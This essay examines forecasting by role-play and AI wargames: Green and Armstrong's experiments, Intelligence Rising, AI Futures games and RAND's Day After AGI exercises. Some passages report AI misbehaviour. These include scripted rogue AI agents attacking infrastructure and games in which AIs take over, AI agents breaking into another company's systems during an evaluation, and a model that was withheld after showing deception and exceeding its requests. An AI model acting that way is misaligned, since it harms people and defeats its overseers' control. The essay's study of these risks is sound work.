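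Green and Armstrong tested the usual advice to stand in an opponent's shoes, which they call role thinking, on nine conflicts. According to *Role Thinking*, 103 students made 107 forecasts this way and were right 33 per cent of the time. Twenty-seven naval postgraduates, who counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, and simulated interaction was right 60 per cent of the time on the same conflicts. Experts did better, at 45 per cent, when researchers had them work systematically from similar past conflicts.

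In a one-sided exercise, a scriptwriter who decides how Beijing would respond to an American move is doing role thinking, and so are blue team members who debate the question. Even if they are experts, they are using a method that barely beat guessing in the experiments.

### Why acting it out might work better

Each step in a conflict depends on the one before. Armstrong (2001) points out in *Role Playing* that a forecaster has to predict one party's proposal, the other's reaction, the first party's reaction to that, and so on until somebody decides. Green and Armstrong add an older finding that people predicting such a chain tend to treat their best guess at each early step as if it were certain. If a forecaster has a 70 per cent chance of getting each of four moves right, given the moves before it, the chance of getting all four right is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, but the forecaster may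 still feel 70 per cent sure. In a simulated interaction, nobody has to predict the whole chain because each player only responds to the latest move.

Armstrong tested whether the role-players' extra information could explain the difference in results. He gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people, asked them to discuss the artists' and supermarket cases from the decision-makers' point of view, and had them predict the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles, so neither the information nor discussion alone explains the difference.

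Roles change what people decide, and observers underestimate by how much. Armstrong asked groups to play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, after a panel of medical scientists had unanimously recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. None of the 83 groups withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent chose to keep selling it and fight a ban by legal and political means, as the real board had done. Only 2 per cent of 71 people said they would do this as individuals, and only 34 per cent of 64 people, mostly economists, predicted that the company would. In a related experiment that Armstrong cites, 39 per cent of people voting alone as absent board members would have removed the drug, but no board that met did so.

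The Panalba case, however, fits the theory poorly. Nobody played the regulator or the patients, so the role-play's success cannot have come from interaction with an opponent. It was also the one case in which game theorists did better than the role-players, at 84 per cent to 76 per cent. Green attributes this to the board behaving like the self-interested calculators that game theory assumes, and he left Panalba out of the later comparison because it had no second party. The case is still useful to anyone running a blue team, because it suggests that people who know what they would do themselves may not know what their own institution would do.

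A live opponent can also make moves that the first side would not have thought of if it had only imagined the opponent. The experiments show that acting out a conflict helps with prediction, but they don't separate this explanation from the one about long chains of moves.

The hosts of a game can still reject its result. In 1999 the managers of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their rivals in a market that the government was about to open. The rivals in the game behaved so differently from what the managers expected that the managers ignored the result. One of them later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it resembles the Midway game, where the players also produced a warning that their hosts rejected.

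### How much weight the experiments can bear

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample. The 105 role-plays add little to it, because ten groups acting out the same dispute are evidence about that dispute only. Green's significance test sensibly treats each conflict as one observation. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight, and the chance of that would be 1 in 256 if the methods were equally good.

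The choice of cases is a bigger worry. If researchers pick conflicts because their outcomes surprised people, unaided judgement will look worse than it is. This may have happened with the artists', footballers' and supermarket cases, where the students did much worse than random guessing, which suggests that the obvious answer was wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, looked for such a bias and found that role-playing cut errors by about as much in easy cases as in hard ones. Without the three suspicious cases, the average for unaided students rises to 43 per cent and the average for simulated interaction to 66 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 23 but remains large.

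Most of the conflicts were also over before anyone forecast them, and for six of the eight the researchers listed the possible decisions afterwards. A list written with hindsight may leave out options that seemed possible at the time. The best evidence against this objection is the footballers' dispute, for which Armstrong wrote the description in early 1982, before negotiations began. Sixty per cent of the role-plays ended in a strike, while only 27 per cent of the unaided forecasts predicted one. On 8 July, well before the players walked out, a newspaper printed his prediction of a strike.

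Green used students to play ministers and trade unionists, and he had a little evidence that casting mattered less than one might think. In one session he gave the leading roles in the steel case to students who called themselves natural leaders or were good with numbers, and these groups were right about as often as the rest. But nearly all the players came from societies much like those of the people they played. New Zealand students know roughly how a New Zealand nurse or manager talks. Only the Euphrates case, with the names disguised, asked them to play governments very unlike their own. Nine groups out of ten got it right, which is encouraging, but this was a single case and an easy one, since half of the unaided students got it right too. The experiments are therefore little help in judging how well Americans or Europeans can play the Chinese government.

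Armstrong also expects role-playing to do best when two parties are in conflict and large changes are under way. For cases with many parties, he looked at the mock conventions that students at Washington and Lee University have held since 1908 to predict a presidential nominee. In the years when opinion polls were also available, the convention and the polls each picked the winner 8 times out of 12. Avin and colleagues cite the forecasting experiments in support of role-play about AI, which meets the condition of large changes. But Green and Armstrong did not test anything like Intelligence Rising, which has four teams whose members negotiate over many simulated years.

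Even where the method works, a single game is weak evidence, because one role-play in these experiments was wrong nearly four times in ten. The most common result across all the groups that played a conflict was right in seven cases out of eight, so most of the value comes from repetition. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a differently worded description. RAND's 52 runs across nine scenarios average fewer than six per scenario.

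Finally, the researchers already favoured the method they were testing. Armstrong had promoted role-playing for years before Green's study. He also arranged with the editor of the *International Journal of Forecasting* to tell Green that the paper would be accepted, provided he dealt reasonably with any substantive objections from reviewers. Armstrong disclosed this arrangement and his worry that participants might have behaved as the experimenters hoped, and he asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. The study compared role-playing with the predictions of game theorists rather than with game theory itself, since Green found no sign that they had built formal models and they typically spent around 40 minutes on each case. These problems don't explain away a doubling of accuracy, but a replication by a sceptic would be stronger evidence than another study by the same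 pair.

### Psychological explanations for misjudging opponents

Green and Armstrong counted wrong forecasts but did not examine whether people had expected too much hostility or too little. Some of the mechanisms psychologists have proposed imply errors in a particular direction. Others, such as mirror-imaging, do not, since a peaceable person will expect peace and an aggressive person will expect a fight. Armstrong cites research showing that mirror-imaging is common, and he thinks it is especially likely when the forecaster is a party to the conflict.

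The partisan reading that Babcock and colleagues found has a more predictable effect. They had 94 pairs of people try to negotiate a settlement in a legal case. Half the pairs learned which side each person was on before reading the evidence, and half learned it afterwards. Of the pairs who learned their sides first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Both groups had the same facts and the same opposing roles, so the difference came from reading the evidence as a partisan. Armstrong still advises assigning roles before participants read the material when the aim is a forecast.

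In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had documented over several decades. They concluded that all of them favour hawks, making leaders more suspicious of a rival, readier to fight and slower to settle. They argued that leaders overrate their chances of winning, attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character but their own to circumstances, and assume that the rival can see they mean no harm. Leaders will also gamble on a long war to avoid accepting a certain loss, and they tend to value an offer less because the rival made it, a bias called reactive devaluation.

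In the best-known test of reactive devaluation, Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in Palo Alto in the 1980s about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 per cent when told it came from unnamed analysts and 44 per cent when told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Maoz and colleagues later found that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

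These results show that a proposal's authorship affects how people judge it, but not that this is a mistake. If a rival wants a deal, that is some evidence that the deal is good for the rival, and a pedestrian who knows little about missiles might reasonably rely on it. The Israeli respondents' judgments are harder to justify, because they gave lower ratings to terms that their own government had drafted. To show that people are making an error, researchers need a case in which the terms are easy to judge on their merits.

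Johnson and colleagues (2006) tested overconfidence in something close to a wargame. People played the leaders of rival states and said beforehand how well they expected to do. On average they expected to do better than they did, and those who expected the most were more likely to attack. Real governments and most AI exercises decide in groups, so Kertzer and colleagues (2022) is also relevant. It compared groups with individuals in three large experiments on reactive devaluation, the tendency to see hostile intent, and gambling to avoid losses. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and having a leader or more diverse members made no real difference.

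Another part of the theory has weaker support, despite its fame. Malle (2006) pooled 173 studies of the claim that people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character, and found an average effect close to zero. The effect did appear for bad events, and conflicts consist largely of bad events, so the hawkish version of the claim may still hold.

Not all errors in actual games are hawkish. The favourable portrayal of China in Intelligence Rising is the opposite of what one would expect from Kahneman and Renshon. This may be because playing a country differs from facing it, or because people who sign up for a game about AI risk are unusually keen on cooperation. It would therefore be a mistake to assume by default that an exercise is too hostile to the rival and correct for that.

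### Wargames run as experiments

Most of these experiments used tasks that took a few minutes to an hour. A few researchers have tried to get the same experimental control in a proper wargame. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer developed the International Crisis War Game to study how cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons affect the chance of nuclear war. Players with nuclear or cyber expertise take named posts in a national security cabinet and spend three hours responding as a team to a crisis with a rival state.

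*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports an experiment with 580 players, in which teams were randomly assigned one of four versions of a crisis. The versions differed only in whether the team's own nuclear command system had a weakness that the enemy might exploit, and whether the team had a way into the enemy's system. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, although some theorists had predicted they would. The greater danger came from teams that had a way into the enemy's system, because their confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A weakness in their own system also led some teams to delegate or automate the authority to launch.

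Players were confident in a secret advantage they could not test, which is the same kind of own-side error that ruined the Midway plan. Random assignment supports comparisons between versions of the game, but it does not make the absolute numbers meaningful. The share of teams that used nuclear weapons, for example, would not be an estimate of how often real cabinets would use them.

Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, use this game to illustrate what they call the wargamer's trilemma. A designer wants a game to be analytically useful, realistic and engaging, but improving one of these tends to weaken the others. A realistic game contains many details that might have caused the result, and the analyst cannot tell which did. A simpler game is easier to analyse, but it may omit whatever would have driven a real decision, and bored players choose carelessly. Extra options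 make play more engaging, but they spread the players' choices more thinly, so the researcher needs many more games to detect a difference.

The International Crisis War Game gives priority to analysis by using invented countries, because players tend to caricature when a setting resembles the real world, as Reddie and colleagues explain. Players given a country called China may act out what they already believe about Beijing instead of working on the problem in front of them. Island Intercept, a cyber wargame about Taiwan, takes that risk by naming the United States and China, as does a later US-China game that compared experts with language models. Inventing countries only partly solves the problem. Reddie and colleagues found that players of their own nuclear game, SIGNAL, treated the large state at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although nothing on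 the board was labelled that way.

The adversary in the International Crisis War Game follows a script so that every team faces identical behaviour, and what a team does in the first round does not change the second. Teams therefore never see an opponent respond to their plans. If Green and Armstrong are right, this removes the feature that makes acting out a conflict more accurate than thinking about it. Researchers can use the game to study how a team's choices change when it acquires a cyber weapon, but not to learn what the other side would do next.

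Invented countries also prevent this kind of study from measuring players' bias about real countries such as China. A researcher could measure it by giving half the teams a rival called China and the other half a rival with the same forces and moves but an invented name. Any difference between the two sets of teams would come from the name and what players associate with it. Stillinger and colleagues used a similar design when they changed only the stated author of the arms plan.

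## How players portray states and companies in AI race games

Unlike the International Crisis War Game, Intelligence Rising has real names, live opponents, and moves that affect later events. Over 43 games, the facilitators saw teams portray the same actors in similar ways. The game has no control group, so these observations cannot show whether a recurring portrayal comes from a prejudice the players share, rules that reward the behaviour, or what the real actor is like. Often there is more than one cause.

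### How the facilitators drew up their findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues supplemented their memories with the record forms, which cover the main events at each stage and include ratings of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, the only co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each of the other three a reminder based on their own forms. The three separately listed answers to three questions, one of them about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. Saeri then led a session in which the three put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and agreed on labels. Twelve of the clusters describe how people play.

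Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had already been swapping lessons for years. The findings also use phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether a pattern held in 25 games or 40. The earliest games were almost four years old by the end of the period, and a facilitator is more likely to remember a game with an invasion of Taiwan than one in which little happened.

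Existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 games for their own members. Seven were for university courses, seven for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, four for AI companies and two for insurance companies. The breakdown has no category for governments, although some of the three games under "other" may have been for them. These games usually had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

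The facilitators think this expertise made the play more realistic, and it probably did where the technology was concerned. It is less clear that a machine learning engineer has any advantage in playing the Chinese leadership, and experience did not help the experts in Green and Armstrong's forecasting experiments. Players with technical backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets, so the same company could behave differently depending on who played it. Comparing the four games for AI companies with the others would help show how realistically outsiders play a company, but the study pools them all.

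### Confident players and changeable presidents

Over the four years, the facilitators saw players become more confident in portraying different actors and arrive knowing more about AI risk. The increase in knowledge is unsurprising, since 27 of the games listed in the study's appendix took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Knowing more about AI risk should help someone play the head of an AI laboratory, but it probably wouldn't help them play the Chinese government, the role in which these mostly Western players had felt least comfortable. Their added confidence in that role may have had little basis.

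American players struggled to switch between the parties when playing the US president, even though this should have been the easiest role for them. The facilitator decides each election by rolling dice, after accounting for factors such as unemployment, the economy and foreign interference. If the other party wins, the same two or three players have to reverse a policy they have defended for four simulated years. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually did great damage to trust and existing agreements, and tended to end badly for the world.

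Prejudice could easily produce this result. The players were mostly young, well educated and affluent, and many lived in Europe. Such a group probably contains few Republicans. The rules also contribute. Only the United States holds elections in the game, so only it can break its word because a new leader takes office. A player who has just become president also expects to do something new.

Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025, for *Seeing the future of AI*, that the race in the game was very sensitive to changes of power in Washington, and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now". He was talking about the Trump administration, which had so far shown less interest in AI safety. This counts in the game's favour, but it is only one transition, and Gruetzemacher was judging a game he helped design.

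Some players' Republican presidents did much more damage than others. This spread seems to show mostly that the players were guessing, since the facilitators themselves say that players find the role difficult. The facilitators instead take it as a reflection of how uncertain the real course of events would be, which might be reasonable if the players understood the role well. A host could reduce the problem with little effort by having a second group of players, ideally people who sympathise with the other party, take over after a transition.

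### China and its company at one table

The players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, planning their moves together. The facilitators had presented them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. The American government team spent its early turns trying to win over the American companies. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

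The players probably came to the games assuming that a Chinese company does what Beijing wants. The rules do make it easier for China to nationalise a company, so a Chinese company has little to gain by resisting. But governments mostly tried to nationalise companies late in the game, and the Chinese teams were sitting together long before that. The facilitators hold much the same view of Chinese companies as the players, and they may be right, but the games can't confirm it. The fact that Chinese companies were honest with their government isn't a separate finding, because a team that plans every move at the same table as its government has few secrets to keep from it.

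The assumption about American companies is easier to test, because in 2026 the American government and an American AI developer had a public dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to summarise what happened next. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September by two votes to one. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply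 Risk Ban*, Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Tension between Washington and American companies over autonomous weapons is one of the twelve clusters in Intelligence Rising. Company teams sometimes turned the government down, and in quite a few games the two sides then agreed that the company would develop the weapons in exchange for resources or friendlier policy. The players therefore anticipated the subject of the real dispute, but in their usual bargain they did not portray a government that would rather blacklist a leading domestic developer than offer it incentives to cooperate.

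Anthropic went to court to keep its place in the Pentagon's supply chain and did not join another bloc. The dispute is good evidence that AI companies don't automatically obey their governments, but only weak evidence against the broader claim that they end up on their own country's side.

### A careful China that invades Taiwan

The Chinese team in Intelligence Rising often put research effort into safety, or had its company do so, and raised the subject with American companies. The facilitators judged that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. When China "won", players had often also reduced the risk from AI as far as they could.

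Players portrayed China as responsible about AI risk but not about much else. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized the island's chip factories. China was also the side more likely to attack when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, so players imagined it taking the danger of AI seriously enough to fight over it.

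Some of the caution surely came from the players themselves. In almost every game at least one actor became a champion of AI safety, and the facilitators concede that this could reflect the players' own biases or a cynical attempt to gain influence. A player who is worried about safety can do more about it as China than as the United States, because the Chinese team faces no elections and its company is usually already cooperating, while an American president has to contend with Congress, the courts and voters. The rules would therefore make China look steadier even if both teams cared equally about safety.

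A simple way to test this would be to run some games in which both countries have the same political constraints. If China still came out as the more careful side, the cause would have to be players' beliefs about China. Games played by Europeans and Americans can't show whether those beliefs are true.

The facilitators may have become part of the pattern. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they grew more accepting of China winning the race, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. Much of this change came from watching mostly Western players portray China. The facilitators then adjudicated more games with a somewhat more favourable view of how a Chinese victory might turn out.

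### Companies that promise safety

The study's facilitators thought players made companies more irresponsible than either government. Company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then often neglected it in their own research. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising to stop advancing capabilities until the safety research is complete, but secretly continues. As the end approached, companies ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to share the cost. Most teams, not just the companies, used underhand methods in private and publicly criticised others for doing the same.

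The last decision in the game is whether to deploy radically transformative AI (RTAI). In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option to delay, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

The players' expectations might explain this. A player who believes that AI companies are reckless will play a reckless company and think of it as realism. Roles can also change behaviour in ways that turn out to be accurate, as they did in Armstrong's Upjohn role-play. The players' own sympathies can't explain it, because so many of them worried about AI risk that some would have waited if they had done what they personally wanted.

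The rules also strongly encourage teams to deploy. Often more than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn. Each rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system spoils the ending. If two systems each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe and both teams deploy, the chance of a good ending is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If one team holds back, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Everybody shares that improvement, but the team that held back gives up its chance to win, and it gets no credit later because the game has ended. A real company that takes a terrible risk and survives still has to face its staff, its customers and the courts the following year.

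Real companies may face a similar temptation, since a company that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless has less reason to wait. The facilitators designed the game around that worry. In 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety requirements, that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check the situation rigorously first.

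In 2026, however, OpenAI slowed down. Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under stricter security, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A month later it confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

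This refutes any claim that AI companies never put safety ahead of a release, but not the finding about RTAI, because OpenAI's choice was much easier than the one at the end of the game. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Unlike any team on the final turn of Intelligence Rising, it still had new products to sell and could build another model.

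OpenAI's two-week pause more closely resembles the pauses some teams made earlier in the game, before they reached the most advanced systems, to gain time for safety checks. The facilitators found that such pauses frequently led to better outcomes but called them "perhaps less realistic". OpenAI's pause was short and followed a serious incident of its own, but the facilitators still seem to have been a little too pessimistic about how realistic such pauses are.

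A single label also hides differences between companies. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its training run, Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, the heads of both companies joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

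Companies' public appeals for caution are weak evidence of whether the players' duplicitous companies are realistic. In Intelligence Rising, company teams urge everyone to be careful but keep going themselves. A real company that does the same could be just as duplicitous, or it could sincerely want a joint slowdown and fear that stopping alone would achieve nothing. A cancelled product is better evidence because the company gives something up. Players also show companies secretly deceiving their governments, which is harder still to check because successful deception leaves no public record.

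### The companies left out and the speed left in

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in these events, were not among the game's usual teams. Players ran large, established firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, and start-ups appeared only as shocks. The designers kept the cast small because, when they added other actors in the early free-form games, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to regulate it had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. They picked Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last.

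According to the study, start-ups were producing the most innovative technology and the best products by the time it was written. Axios reported in 2025 that teams could represent companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up. But the findings about "AI firms" in the 43 games come from people imagining the boards of conglomerates. It's not obvious which way this biases the findings. Alphabet can delay an AI model and live off advertising, while a start-up that sells little except AI has more to lose. But a start-up may also have founders and employees who joined because they were worried about the technology and may be more willing to stop.

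This error came from the designers, so better role-playing could not have corrected it. The players themselves often objected to scenarios in which one company became rich enough to determine the future alone. The facilitators accept that the players may be right about markets, but suspect a failure of imagination. They point out that the East India Company once held power on a scale that would seem just as strange today.

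The designers were luckier with the speed of AI progress, since the game's accelerated timeline proved more accurate than their own forecasts. They had chosen it partly because a short timeline keeps the world's politics recognisable. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament also expected slower progress, underestimating AI's benchmark scores on every question due to resolve in 2024 or 2025.

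Players on government teams were slow and unimaginative, and some were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were automating large parts of the economy or closing in on RTAI. It is now much harder to argue that the game made governments look slow by greatly exaggerating the speed of progress and so giving them an impossible task.

Another problem is the limit of two policy actions every two years, which gives an American president only four in a full term. Real governments are slow, but they have thousands of officials working on different problems at once. The designers wanted to make attention scarce, which is reasonable in a four-hour game. But a government team that spends one action on Taiwan and one on the next election does nothing about AI for two years, however alarmed its players are.

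### Changing which state is worried

In Intelligence Rising, each state's character depends on who plays it. In some AI Futures games, the organisers have instead decided a state's character in advance. One participant has described two such games. In the first, which was close to a scenario known as Plan A, the American leadership was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership had those qualities and also refused to accept American dominance in AI. The laboratories, Europe and the AI safety community behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

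The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk of an AI takeover. China would lose that race, so it will take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has much less to offer because it has fewer chips and fewer allies. In this game, even Brazil, an economic partner, was too afraid of opposing the United States to support China's proposal. Even if China put all its effort into safety and catching up on computing power, it might still be unable to stop an American leader who didn't care about the danger.

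That argument is plausible, and it makes the responsible China of Intelligence Rising less reassuring, because how much China's good intentions helped depended on the starting position the designers gave it. In Intelligence Rising, a careful China often made the world safer, partly because it had a real chance of reaching RTAI first. In the AI Futures game, China started well behind, with only about nine months left before superintelligence.

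But the two results don't establish the argument. If the humans had an even chance in both versions, they would win the first game and lose the second by luck one time in four. Besides the change in which state was worried, the humans may have faced a more dangerous opponent in one game than in the other, because the AI player drew its goals from a range that ran from friendly to hostile. One of the organisers also thought China had played too timidly and should have pushed for a deal much earlier. If so, the AIs may have won because of one player's caution rather than China's weak position.

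The leaders' worry and competence also changed together, so even repeating these two games many times could not show which mattered. Separating their effects would take four versions for each country, with leaders who were worried and competent, only worried, only competent, or neither. The organisers would need to keep the AI's goals fixed and run each version several times with different people. Five runs of each of the eight versions would make 40 games, nearly as many as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years.

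## Government exercises built on a scripted AI crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI series, all the players are on the American side. China, the terrorists and the AI appear only in briefings that RAND wrote beforehand, whereas in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures game someone plays China and can surprise the American players. The RAND players often include current or former government staff, so these exercises may come closer to policy than the other games do. Girven counted 52 runs up to October 2025, which took more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 or 14 people a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

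### How the format works

In the two-hour sessions, players usually form the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, but the role-play is light. Someone playing the Treasury secretary, for example, represents the department's interests but may depart from them, and doesn't have to imitate a real secretary. Players don't have to prepare, and they start from courses of action drafted by RAND.

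The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND tells players to assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today, except where the script changes them. After the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first advice. Some groups also work out what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or make it less severe.

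RAND developed this planning method in the early 1990s, according to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), and named it after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In a scenario from a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson noted that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This one mismatch is weak evidence against the method, because the method does not claim to forecast.

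Lawson's broader and more serious complaint is that scripts of this kind treat a catastrophe as inevitable, and that journalists then take the worry of serious people as evidence that it is coming. He was writing about AI companies, which have begun running their own "day after" exercises and have a commercial interest in what Congress concludes. RAND is a nonprofit and sells no AI, but its donors for this work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of research on catastrophic AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

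### A cyberattack with several suspects

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles and hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

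In every run, players spent the first turn arguing about the culprit, because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help almost immediately to lock down networks, which would be hard to get while mobilising against China. Fear of further attacks made players more willing to act aggressively. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

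The people making these judgments varied a good deal from run to run:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
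| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts. In the third run, nine of the twelve were junior analysts and only one had worked in government. Smith and colleagues record whether an issue came up in all four runs or only in some, which is more exact than the phrase "most games" in the Intelligence Rising study. But they don't separate the officials' comments from the analysts'. Comparing the third run with the fourth would have helped show whether experience in government changes what people ask for.

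The choice of players also affects what looks like a gap in the government's defences. Players were unsure which infrastructure to protect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. RAND had invited current officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Homeland Security is not among those departments, although one of the former officials may have worked there. Players in all four runs also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down vulnerable systems. They may well have been right, but players with two hours and no preparation may report a capability as missing only because they don't know about it. Anyone using their list of gaps to plan investment should first check it with the responsible agencies.

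### Same script, opposite advice

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence reports a $200 billion Chinese effort to build AGI. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the US government for direct support. Players wanted a way to check both the Chinese timetable and the company's claim.

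The players' advice depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures.

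Since the groups faced the same crisis, these disagreements must have come largely from the players. A host could therefore change the result by inviting different people. China hawks would probably recommend acceleration and AI safety researchers an accommodation, and neither result would show which policy was wiser. The correlation between players' beliefs and their advice also doesn't show that the beliefs led to the advice, since someone who already favours acceleration has a reason to play down the risks.

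All six groups started from the premise of a Chinese sprint, so RAND can't tell from these runs how much of the pressure to accelerate came from that premise. It could test this by telling half the groups that China's programme was going well and the other half that it was failing, then comparing their advice.

### A pandemic and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject specialists, the largest set of exercises on a single scenario with published results. The players faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. They debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or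 concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is sound advice for natural outbreaks too, so a government could follow it even if the scenario's assumptions about AI turned out to be wrong, but for the same reason the preference is weak evidence about AI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of their jobs faster than existing safety nets could cope. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the games were built around an AI that causes profound economic disruption. Players drew more on their own experience when they discussed which safety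 nets would fail first and what might replace them. RAND also has a cyber scenario called Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed among those due for a report.

### How the script steers the players

RAND hides the attacker's identity in the first turn of Robot Insurgency and invites the players to discuss it. The report's first takeaway is that attribution matters. The scenario also has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, and the first capability on the players' list is a way to shut systems down selectively. The advice may still be good, but it is not much of a finding that players discussed subjects already in the script. Smith and colleagues do not print the courses of action offered to players, so readers can't tell which recommendations came from those options and which the players thought of themselves.

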